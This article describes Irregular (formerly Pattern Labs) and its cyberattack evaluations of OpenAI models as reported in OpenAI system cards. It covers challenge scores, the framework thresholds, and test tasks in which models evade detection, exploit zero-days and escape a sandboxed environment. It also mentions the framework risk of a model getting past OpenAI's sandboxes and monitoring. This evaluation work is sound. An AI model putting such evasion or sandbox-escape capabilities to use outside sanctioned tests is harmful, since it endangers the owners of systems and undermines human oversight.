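# Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) and the cybersecurity assessments in OpenAI's system cards

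## The firm, the system card and the risk rating

Irregular is a private Israeli company that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Since April 2025, OpenAI has published summaries of the firm's findings in its safety documents for new models. Dan Lahav, the chief executive, and Omer Nevo, the chief technology officer, founded the firm in 2023 as Pattern Labs and renamed it in 2025. Lahav had been an AI researcher at IBM and Nevo a development manager at Google Research; they met through competitive debating, according to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. The venture capital firm Sequoia invested $30 million, and a few weeks later Sequoia, Redpoint and several smaller investors added about $50 million. Irregular announced the funding in September 2025, at a valuation of $450 million according to Globes' *Israeli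 AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). A year later it had doubled its staff to 50 and was raising more money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, though the round was not final when Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) appeared.

Irregular's customers for this work include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, the firm lists a white paper with Anthropic on confidential inference (running a model while keeping it and the user's data protected from outsiders) and a paper with the research institute RAND on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Researchers at Google DeepMind have used Irregular's test platform for a paper on AI cyberattack capabilities. The UK government also hires Irregular to vet the cyber capabilities of advanced models.

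### What a system card is

A system card is the safety document that OpenAI publishes when it releases a model. It usually opens with a short account of how OpenAI trained the model. Test results follow, covering subjects such as hallucination, bias and how easily users can talk the model out of its refusals. OpenAI runs some of the tests itself and outside organisations run others, with each organisation's findings mostly getting a few paragraphs. The card also gives OpenAI's ratings of the model's most dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack.

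OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), dated 5 December 2024, is a useful baseline because it predates the firm's appearance in OpenAI's system cards. It covers o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The card has sections on outside work by Apollo Research, which tested for deception, and METR, a nonprofit that measures how much models can do unaided, but none on work by Pattern Labs. The acknowledgements name six red-teaming organisations (groups that probe a model for risks): Apollo Research, Faculty, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, METR and Virtue AI. Neither Pattern Labs nor either of its founders is thanked. The firm may have done work that the card doesn't name, but nothing in the card suggests that it did. Globes includes GPT-4 among the OpenAI models whose testing the firm says it influenced, but Irregular names only o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 as models whose cards cite its evaluations.

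OpenAI rated o1's cyber risk Low based on its own capture-the-flag challenges. In a capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, the solver attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. OpenAI ran over a hundred of them, drawn from high-school, collegiate and professional competitions. The model had a standard hacking toolkit and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. With 12 attempts at each task, o1 completed 46% of the high-school challenges and 13% each of the collegiate and professional ones. Its predecessor, o1-preview, had done slightly better on the high-school challenges and much better on the collegiate ones, which OpenAI attributed largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. OpenAI concluded that o1 did not advance real-world exploitation enough to count as Medium.

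A low score may understate what a model can do. OpenAI called its own results a lower bound, since other prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more ability. Choosing the prompts, tools and settings that let a model do its best in a test is called elicitation, and METR's part of the same card shows how large its effect can be. With a simple set of tools, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the tools, o1 did better than that model, and METR still judged about 70% of the remaining failures to be probably spurious, for instance because the model had not used the tools correctly. These were general tasks, not cyberattacks, but the same doubt applies to any test that a model fails.

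### From four levels to two thresholds

The Low rating came from the first version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's December 2023 policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. It had a scorecard with four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) for each of four risks: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if its score after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was High or lower.

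Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, dropped the two lower levels and kept High and Critical as capability thresholds. The categories are now biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under the earlier scorecard, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored High after safeguards. High now describes what the model can do, and OpenAI may release it once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

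A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says it could do this by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with a fair level of defence, or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The concern behind this threshold is that a large increase in familiar kinds of attack would upset the current balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI also lists the risk that a model able to act alone for long stretches might get past the sandboxes and monitoring the company uses to keep track of it.

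There are also two ways to reach Critical. A model qualifies if, with tools but no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the maker, for which no fix exists.) It also qualifies if, starting from no more than a general goal, it can invent new ways of attacking "hardened targets" and carry them out from start to finish. OpenAI fears that a single actor could use such a model to cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself.

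At the High threshold, OpenAI must have security controls in place. It must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model outside the company, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before it uses the model on a large scale internally. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. Its policy is to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for that level.

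Neither definition contains a test score, so someone has to decide what counts as a reasonably hardened target or an operationally relevant flaw, and whether results on exercises bear on it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objects that High depends on automation, when a model might make human attackers far more effective well before it automates anything. This objection matters for reading the firm's findings because Pattern Labs framed its early conclusions in terms of how much a model would help a human attacker, which is not quite what the High threshold covers.

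The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, interprets the test results. It also reviews and approves the accounts of how each kind of harm could come about, and recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes these recommendations as ranging from approval to a request for more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The group can have a more decisive role in the system cards. In the o3 and o4-mini card, OpenAI wrote that the group "determined" that neither model reached High.

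When deciding which risks to track, OpenAI commits to drawing on its own research and, "where appropriate", on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government and its partners. External experts also inform the threat models, and OpenAI may use evaluations developed by others. None of these provisions gives an outside tester a vote on the rating or ties the rating to a tester's conclusion. The Safety Advisory Group can therefore consider an assessment by Irregular as evidence, but OpenAI decides how much weight to give it.

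These thresholds were still in force in August 2026, when OpenAI restated the Critical definition in almost the same words. Later that month it announced that it was rewriting the framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### How the firm's challenges work

The firm's basic test is a suite of narrow tasks with one objective each, which it calls atomic challenges. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes three kinds:

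- Evasion challenges test whether a model can avoid detection by security controls and monitoring systems.
- Network attack simulation covers common attack flows, reconnaissance, and the handling of network protocols and of components such as firewalls and file servers.
- Vulnerability discovery and exploitation covers reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), code analysis, cryptography, and turning a flaw into a working attack.

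The challenges use the capture-the-flag (CTF) format. The model gets a target and some tools, and it succeeds if it recovers the flag, so each attempt has a clear yes-or-no result. The challenges are less realistic than real attacks because each is built with a solution, while a real target may have no usable flaw or may have a defender watching. Failure on easy challenges is therefore decent evidence that a model falls short of High, provided the elicitation was good. Success is weaker evidence that a model has reached High, because the framework's criteria involve hardened targets and complete operations.

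The firm sorts its challenges into easy, medium and hard. The assessment of o3 and o4-mini used 36 challenges, of which 19 were easy, 13 medium and 4 hard. Because there were only four hard challenges, solving one more raises the share of hard challenges solved by 25 percentage points.

Models do not behave the same way twice, so testers run each challenge several times. That leaves two ways of keeping score, and OpenAI's summary of the firm's work on o3 and o4-mini uses both. The average success rate is the share of attempts that succeed on each challenge, averaged over the challenges. The other figure is the number of challenges that the model solved at least once. An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose two models each make ten attempts at five challenges:

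| Challenge | Model A, successes in 10 attempts | Model B, successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average success rate | 28% | 28% |
| Solved at least once | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

Both models succeed in 14 of 50 attempts. Model A reliably completes a narrow range of tasks, while Model B can complete twice as many, mostly through luck or repeated attempts.

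The count of solved challenges also depends on how many attempts the testers give the model. If a model has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 10%, this is 10% for one attempt, about 65% for ten and over 99% for fifty. The expected average success rate is 10% regardless of the number of attempts.

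Which figure matters more depends on the attacker. An attacker who can easily try again, for instance on a copy of the target's software at home, needs only one success. The average is a better guide for an attacker inside a company's network, who may get only one attempt before an alarm goes off. Percentages from different cards also aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's figures for o1 appear to be the share of challenges completed within 12 attempts, which is a more generous measure than an average over single attempts, and the challenges were different.

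The two scores are hard to combine even within the o3 and o4-mini system card. OpenAI gave the averages by challenge type and the number solved by difficulty, but not how many attempts were made or how many challenges there were of each type. A reader therefore can't tell whether a middling average in evasion reflects steady success on half the challenges or occasional success on nearly all of them.

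### The cards and their ratings

The table sets the o1 card beside the first cards to include the firm's findings.

| Card | Date | Findings by the firm | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | None | Low |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Yes, as Pattern Labs | Below High |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | Below High |

"Below High" is a wide category because version 2 has no finer grades beneath it. OpenAI's models were still rated below High for cybersecurity near the end of 2025. ChatGPT agent, released that July, was rated High, but for biological risk. On OpenAI's own capture-the-flag test, GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By December, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High for cybersecurity.

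The firm also assessed later models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, and the risk ratings rose over the same period. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which it had not yet released.

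## o3, o4-mini and GPT-5: limited help to an attacker

Pattern Labs' findings first appeared in OpenAI's system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, published on 16 April 2025. The firm tested GPT-5 before its release that August. Both times, it used its atomic challenges and concluded that the models would be of limited help to an attacker. In the table, the first three rows show average success rates and the rest show the number of challenges each model solved.

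| | o3 | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Network attack simulation | 29% | 25% | 49% |
| Vulnerability discovery and exploitation | 29% | 34% | 35% |
| Easy challenges solved | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium challenges solved | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 8 of 14 |
| Hard challenges solved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| All challenges solved | 23 of 36 | 23 of 36 | 25 of 36 |

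### April 2025: o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI gave its outside testers early versions of both models as well as the final release candidates. It did not say which versions produced the firm's scores.

o3 and o4-mini did about equally well overall. o4-mini, the smaller model, solved two more medium challenges than o3 and two fewer easy ones. With so few challenges this could be luck, but the difficulty labels may also be only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. Pattern Labs also compared o3 with o3-mini, an older small model. o3 solved several challenges that o3-mini had failed, and did better on the ones that both could solve. OpenAI didn't publish o3-mini's scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

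Irregular found that the models did some strategic planning. According to its website, when they had a target's source code, they occasionally compiled it to make a copy that they could test more easily. But they were bad at keeping track of their progress. In some runs they found information that was key to getting further into a system and then ignored it. OpenAI describes a related failure, in which the model mistook a tactical setback for a serious one and changed its whole strategy. Such errors matter little in a task with two or three steps, but they could make a long operation fail, because each step depends on earlier ones.

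Pattern Labs concluded that o3 "would provide only limited assistance to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator". In the system card this conclusion covers o3 alone, although o4-mini had solved just as many challenges. On its own page, the firm wrote that both models "do not pose a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool". This is a broader claim than the one in the card, which addresses how much o3 would help someone who already knows how to attack, but not how much it would help a beginner. The firm didn't say what level of risk it would count as significant.

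### August 2025: GPT-5

GPT-5 is a group of models with a router that sends each request to a faster or slower one. The firm's results in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) are for gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model and the successor to o3. The model had 50 turns, or rounds of interaction, on each challenge. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), organisations testing for cyber risk had access to versions of the model with and without safety mitigations. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain many of the failures.

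gpt-5-thinking solved several challenges that o3 had failed. It again solved none of the hard ones, though the firm reported significant progress on some of them. The failure on hard challenges was its stated reason for concluding that the model would provide "limited assistance" to a moderately skilled operator, as it had concluded for o3.

The card includes a case study of one network challenge, NAS-Proxy, which o3 had not solved. The network had four machines: a client computer, a web server, a proxy that relayed traffic between them, and a storage device with shared files. The flag was on the client. The model had to work out how the client and server communicated from files on the storage device. The intended solution was to impersonate the server, redirect the client to the fake server and get the client to send the flag.

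In one of its successful attempts, gpt-5-thinking first attacked the client directly and failed. It then surveyed the network and read the files on the storage device, including logs of the client's activity. After briefly trying the server and the proxy, it went back to the client by the indirect route. It prepared the fake machines before making the change that redirected the client to them. It also wrote out its plan, linking the steps to what it had found in the logs.

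This is better evidence of planning than the flag alone, because a model can sometimes find a flag by chance. The steps were of little use individually and had to come in the right order. The model also changed its approach after setbacks while keeping what it had learned, which o3 had often failed to do. Still, the firm chose this example because it highlighted the model's abilities, and OpenAI did not publish how often the model solved the challenge. The challenge's designers had also left everything needed for the impersonation on the storage device, where the model could find it.

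Irregular's own page about GPT-5 is less flattering. In some runs the model identified the right path but didn't take it, either because it dismissed it as unlikely to work or because it pursued simpler ideas that led nowhere. The firm judged GPT-5 capable of sophisticated reasoning and execution, "but not reliably", and short of "a dependable offensive security tool". That unreliability matters less to an attacker who can keep retrying on a copy of the target.

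### How much changed between April and August

Both assessments used 36 challenges. o3 and o4-mini each solved 23 (64%), and gpt-5-thinking solved 25 (69%). The difference is small, and the sets may not have been identical. The April set had 19 easy and 13 medium challenges, while the August set had 18 and 14. The firm may have moved one challenge from easy to medium, or replaced some challenges and ended up with the same total. OpenAI didn't explain the change.

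The counts for o3 and gpt-5-thinking may not be directly comparable. If the challenge sets were identical and o3's count of 23 still stood in August, gpt-5-thinking made a net gain of two. If "several" new successes means at least three, it must then have failed at least one challenge that o3 had solved. This is quite possible, given how much results vary between attempts, but a change in the set would explain it just as well. The testing conditions may also have differed. OpenAI gave the limit of 50 turns only for GPT-5 and did not give the number of attempts for any of the models.

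The averages changed more than the totals did. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the average for network attack simulation rose by 20 percentage points, and the average for vulnerability discovery and exploitation rose by 6 points. The average for evasion did not change.

Taken together, the averages and totals give a rough idea of how reliable the models were on the challenges they could solve. Unsolved challenges add nothing to the average, so:

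overall average = share of challenges solved × average success rate on solved challenges

If the three types of challenge were equally common, o3's average success rate would be about 36% overall. Dividing that by the 64% of challenges it solved gives a success rate of about 57% on those challenges. The same calculation for gpt-5-thinking gives 45% overall and about 65% on solved challenges. The real mix of types is unknown, however, so the success rate on solved challenges could be anywhere from 45% to 80% for o3 and from 50% to 73% for gpt-5-thinking. If the types were equally common, GPT-5's advantage came more from succeeding consistently than from solving new challenges, which fits the firm's statement that GPT-5 did better than o3 on challenges both could solve.

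### OpenAI's own tests and the rating

OpenAI rated all three models below High for cybersecurity, citing their results on its own capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and on a cyber range, an emulated network in which a model must chain several steps into a complete operation.

OpenAI ran the same kind of CTF test as for o1, again with 12 attempts at each challenge:

| Level of challenge | o3 | o4-mini |
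|---|---|---|
| High school | 89% | 80% |
| Collegiate | 68% | 55% |
| Professional | 59% | 41% |

This was a big jump from o1's 13% on the professional challenges. OpenAI attributed it to better tool use and a greater ability to benefit from long runs, but still judged that neither model could "sufficiently succeed" at the professional level. OpenAI gave no pass mark, so it's unclear how far short 59% fell.

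The cyber range results were clearer. OpenAI built two scenarios for o3 and o4-mini. One imitated the network of a small online retailer, where the model started with access to one machine and had to reach sensitive data in cloud storage. The other was an easier exercise with two machines. OpenAI gave the models either the goal and a login key, those plus a rough plan, or part of the code for a solution. No model solved either scenario without the code. With it, o3 and o4-mini solved both fairly consistently. Without help, o4-mini reached every intermediate milestone in the easier scenario but failed to exploit the final flaw. OpenAI concluded that neither model posed a high risk of autonomous operations. The results bear quite directly on the part of the High definition that concerns complete operations, since the models could not finish even simple ones unaided.

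For GPT-5, OpenAI expanded the range to five scenarios and ran each one 30 times. gpt-5-thinking solved none of them unaided, and with hints it occasionally solved two of the easier ones. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did better, solving the two-machine scenario unaided in two runs and, with hints, becoming the first model to solve the online retailer scenario. OpenAI thought the smaller model probably did better because it typically worked at greater length. OpenAI judged that the results still fell short of significant cyber risk, because the two-machine scenario required little depth of skill and the model needed considerable help with the others.

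Tests like these can miss an ability when a model is run only a few times. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI model, failed the two-machine scenario in all 16 of its original runs but succeeded once when OpenAI ran it 30 times. A model with a one-in-30 chance of success has about a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row.

OpenAI found gpt-5-thinking comparable to o3 on the CTF challenges. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports 27% for GPT-5, which is lower than any of o3's percentages from April, so the figure probably comes from a different set of challenges or stricter scoring.

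OpenAI's tests thus found little or no progress from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, whereas Pattern Labs found a clear improvement, especially on networks. Pattern Labs used different challenges and its own elicitation methods, and either could explain the difference. One commercial result also suggests that OpenAI's tests missed something. De Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that GPT-5 doubled the performance of the automated hacking system their company sells. However, Pattern Labs' published results leave out gpt-5-thinking-mini, the model that did best on OpenAI's range.

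### Where the findings appear in the two cards

The o3 and o4-mini card presents Pattern Labs' findings in a section on third-party assessments, along with those of METR and Apollo Research. The cyber rating is in a separate chapter on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI introduces the results in that chapter as "the evaluations we conducted to inform this assessment", and doesn't mention Pattern Labs when it explains the rating. It does mention outside testers' work in a general warning that better elicitation might reveal abilities that neither its own tests nor its partners' had found.

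The GPT-5 card puts the firm's findings in the Preparedness chapter, directly after OpenAI's own cyber results. The firm ends by saying, in almost exactly the words of OpenAI's definition of High, that gpt-5-thinking does neither of the things the definition lists. The main difference is that the firm says the model does not "enable" the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws, while the definition is about automating it. Taken literally, the firm's wording rules out more than the framework requires.

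The new position means that OpenAI presented the firm's findings as part of its evidence on cyber capability. But OpenAI made the same change for other testers. METR's findings moved to the part of the chapter on AI self-improvement, and those of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, appeared in the part on biology. This looks like a new layout for the whole card, so it needn't mean that Pattern Labs' work counted for more in August than in April. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-5 cyber rating still cites only its own CTF and range results.

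The close match in wording is also hard to interpret. The card attributes the "limited assistance" conclusion to Pattern Labs, but it doesn't say who wrote the sentence that closely matches the framework's definition. The firm may have written it after considering the High threshold, or OpenAI may have added it to connect the findings to the rating. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, OpenAI said that it and its testers agree on or write the excerpts together, and that it has "the final say" on what goes into system cards. It also shows testers any summary of their work before publishing it, so Pattern Labs probably saw the sentence even if it didn't write it. Irregular's own page on GPT-5 doesn't mention the threshold, but the page isn't a fully independent check because OpenAI reviewed it for confidentiality and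 accuracy before publication.

Neither card explains how the Safety Advisory Group weighed the firm's findings. The group could have studied them closely in April, even though they were in another chapter, or given them little weight in August. OpenAI's tests and the firm's conclusions supported the same rating each time, so the outcomes don't show whether the firm could change a rating.

OpenAI's general statements suggest that outside testing plays a supporting role. In its survey answers, OpenAI described outside testing of o3 as "an additional layer of validation for key risks". In November 2025, it wrote that independent evaluations "supplement" those under the Preparedness Framework and help inform release decisions. In the same account, it said that it had asked a panel of experts to test ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 on biological scenarios of their own, and that this exercise was part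 of the overall assessment for releasing both models. It did not say this there about Pattern Labs' cyber tests.

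## From GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-6 Astra: ratings of High and Critical

In August 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5 below High for cybersecurity, and thirteen months later it released a model it rated Critical. All six cards in the table include results from Irregular. The first three percentages are average success rates on the firm's atomic challenges, and the last two columns cover CyScenarioBench, its suite of long, multi-stage attack scenarios.

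| Model | Card | OpenAI's cyber rating | Network attack simulation | Vulnerability discovery and exploitation | Evasion | Scenarios solved | Scenario average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Below High | 79% | 80% | 49% | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High | 86% | 72% | 53% | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | High | 88% | 73% | 48% | 5 of 11 | 11% |
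| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | High | 98% | 92% | 54% | 7 of 11 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | High | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 | 59% |

Irregular changed its challenges and test settings along the way, so small differences between rows mean little.

### December 2025: skills without operations

GPT-5.2-Codex is a version of GPT-5.2 built for long coding tasks. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), Irregular gave it up to 1,000 turns per challenge, twenty times GPT-5's limit, and ran only medium and hard challenges. The model did well on network and vulnerability challenges but completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. A successful run cost an average of $5.90 in usage fees for vulnerability challenges and $32.80 for network challenges.

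Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls this the "composition gap". In a scenario, the model has to combine techniques, choose between paths on partial evidence, keep track of what it has done and recover from failed steps. GPT-5.2-Codex had most of the individual techniques but couldn't reliably sequence and adapt them over a long run. The firm needed scenarios as well as atomic challenges because a model could score 80% on single skills and still be unable to break into a network by itself. Irregular judged that GPT-5.2-Codex could assist moderately skilled operators and help highly skilled ones with narrow subtasks, a stronger conclusion than the "limited assistance" it had reported for GPT-5. It added that other scaffolding (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools) might improve the scenario results.

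OpenAI used its own method to decide the rating. It studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It tested for these skills with professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, its cyber range, and CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real flaws in web applications. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough for High. OpenAI wrote that they had reviewed these results and "other relevant information", which may have included Irregular's findings, though OpenAI didn't name them.

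### February and March 2026: High as a precaution

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. But OpenAI could no longer rule this out, because the model had passed all three of its tests. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary for High but not sufficient, because CTF challenges have scripted solutions, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the cyber range lacks the defences and monitoring of a hardened target.

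GPT-5.3-Codex improved on GPT-5.2-Codex mainly in the cyber range, where it passed 12 of 15 scenarios and the older model passed 8. The two models had the same CTF score. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102.

Irregular's results gave little reason to raise the rating. GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on networks (86% to 68%) but slightly lower on vulnerabilities (72% to 75%). GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model, scored higher than both in each category, with 100% and 80%. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every CyScenarioBench scenario. OpenAI published these results but based the High rating on its own three tests. It didn't discuss why the model passed most of OpenAI's cyber range but none of Irregular's scenarios. Irregular's scenarios may be harder,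 which would fit OpenAI's warning that its range is easier than a real network.

A month later, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the same rating for the same reason, although it had passed one fewer cyber range scenario than GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular again allowed up to 1,000 turns. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model solved 14 of 17 medium atomic challenges and all 5 hard ones. It also solved 5 of the 11 scenarios, while GPT-5.2 Thinking had solved one. Its average success rate across all the scenarios was 11%, or about one success in four attempts on the five it solved. Irregular interpreted these results as a higher capability for long operations. This was the firm's first substantial evidence of such a capability, and it came after OpenAI had already moved to High.

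### April 2026: the firm describes something close to High

GPT-5.5 solved every atomic challenge at least once and 7 of the 11 scenarios. It was also more reliable, succeeding in about 41% of attempts on the scenarios it could solve. Each success on CyScenarioBench cost 2.7 times less than with GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

Irregular's conclusion was much stronger than before. It said that GPT-5.5 gave "significant uplift" to novices and moderately skilled operators on tasks such as vulnerability research, and could even assist highly skilled ones. It believed that the model "may remove some existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" because it could find and exploit useful flaws automatically. That wording is essentially the definition of High with "may" and "some" added, and OpenAI explicitly attributes it to Irregular, which it did not do for the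 similar sentence in the GPT-5 card. Irregular still thought that weak operational security, or difficulty avoiding detection and attribution, would limit the model in real attacks.

This conclusion can't have caused the move to High, which OpenAI had made two models earlier. OpenAI was now more concerned with ruling out Critical. For this it used VulnLMP, an internal test in which a model searches for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers, sometimes for days. GPT-5.5 found credible leads but never turned one into a complete working exploit, which OpenAI cited as evidence against Critical. OpenAI also cautioned against reading too much into the model's cyber range result, 14 scenarios out of 15, because the model had limited ability to find and exploit new flaws.

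### July 2026: real software and hardware

By this point, the atomic suite could show little further progress except in evasion. Irregular also wanted to test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in current products when nobody has planted a flaw or written up a solution. Most benchmarks don't measure this, so it built FrontierCyber. The model receives a real system and an objective that the testers can verify, but no hint about where to look. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty before running it, then adjusts the estimate based on what models achieve.

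Low scores on FrontierCyber are hard to interpret, because some of the challenges may be impossible and no one knows how many.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the totals differ because some devices weren't available for every run. Irregular judged Sol on par with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tested Sol, found a clearer improvement. Sol completed the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for GPT-5.5.

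A success rate of about 10% sounds low, but each success meant compromising a product in common use. Irregular describes three cases in general terms:

- In a widely used database system, Sol found a zero-day that let someone with a read-only account take control well beyond their permissions. Irregular estimated that this would typically take an experienced practitioner several days.
- On several current phone models with the latest security updates, it found a zero-day that let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files.
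- It escaped from a sandboxed program environment by exploiting a flaw that the developers had just fixed in their source code. They had added the fix 55 minutes before the test began. Sol had a working attack five hours after the fix, and the corrected version reached users four days later.

GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the flaws, so Irregular did not regard these findings as a new threshold. The firm reported that Sol still had clear limitations against hardened targets, in coordinating operations and in operational security. It tested Sol without the safeguards in OpenAI's released product, so its results reflect the model's capabilities rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

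OpenAI kept the rating at High. Irregular's remarks about hardened targets support that decision, but OpenAI again named VulnLMP as its evidence against Critical. Sol had taken one flaw further than GPT-5.5 could, but it had not produced a complete exploit either.

### September 2026: GPT-6 Astra

Irregular scored Astra and Sol on the same version of FrontierCyber. The table adds Sol's July scores, which differ on every suite.

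| | Sol, July | Sol, September | Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| Easy | 5 of 44 (11%) | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 10 of 77 (13%) | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 4 of 67 (6%) | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved | 7 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 28% | 27% | 59% |
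| Network attack simulation | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability discovery and exploitation | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 56% | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved about two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* mentions zero-days in a database system, in the part of a common browser that runs websites' code, and on an up-to-date phone, where an app could alter text messages that it was only allowed to read. For the browser attack, Irregular had switched off the content sandbox, so in ordinary use an attacker would need a second flaw to escape it. This qualifies the firm's July statement that FrontierCyber targets keep their production defences.

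Astra succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts at the scenarios it could solve, up from 45% for Sol. Irregular estimated that each success cost roughly a third as much as Sol's, assuming the same price per token. It concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

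Evasion scores have not shown the same progress. Astra failed two of the 22 atomic challenges, and both must have been evasion challenges, since it averaged 100% on the other two types. The evasion average has stayed between 48% and 56% in the cards from o3 onwards. Irregular dropped the easy challenges after GPT-5, so models may have improved even though the average was flat. Evasion is probably the most important of the three skills for an attacker who needs to stay unnoticed in a monitored network.

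### How far the scores can be compared

Between July and September, Sol's overall FrontierCyber success rate rose from 10% to 15% and its atomic scores fell by four to six percentage points, even though the model hadn't changed. Irregular's September page doesn't explain these changes. The FrontierCyber set had grown, and CyScenarioBench had lost one scenario, probably one that Sol had solved. Irregular may also have rerun the tests with different tools. Astra's September success rate was four times Sol's July rate, but about 2.5 times Sol's September rate, which is the like-for-like comparison.

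The difficulty labels are also unreliable. In September, Sol solved 14% of Easy, 15% of Medium and 17% of Hard challenges, so its success rate did not fall as predicted difficulty rose. Astra did best on Easy challenges but better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular may have moved challenges between bands after July, which could help explain why Sol's rate on Hard nearly tripled, but not why its overall rate rose. Only the Elite label has matched the results, with no challenges solved, and that band contains only a handful of challenges.

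GPT-5.2-Codex's scores also changed between runs. In December, Irregular reported 79% on networks and 80% on vulnerabilities. In the firm's rerun, which OpenAI published in February, the model scored 68% and 75%. Differences of this size between two models therefore aren't strong evidence that one is better, unless Irregular tested them under the same conditions.

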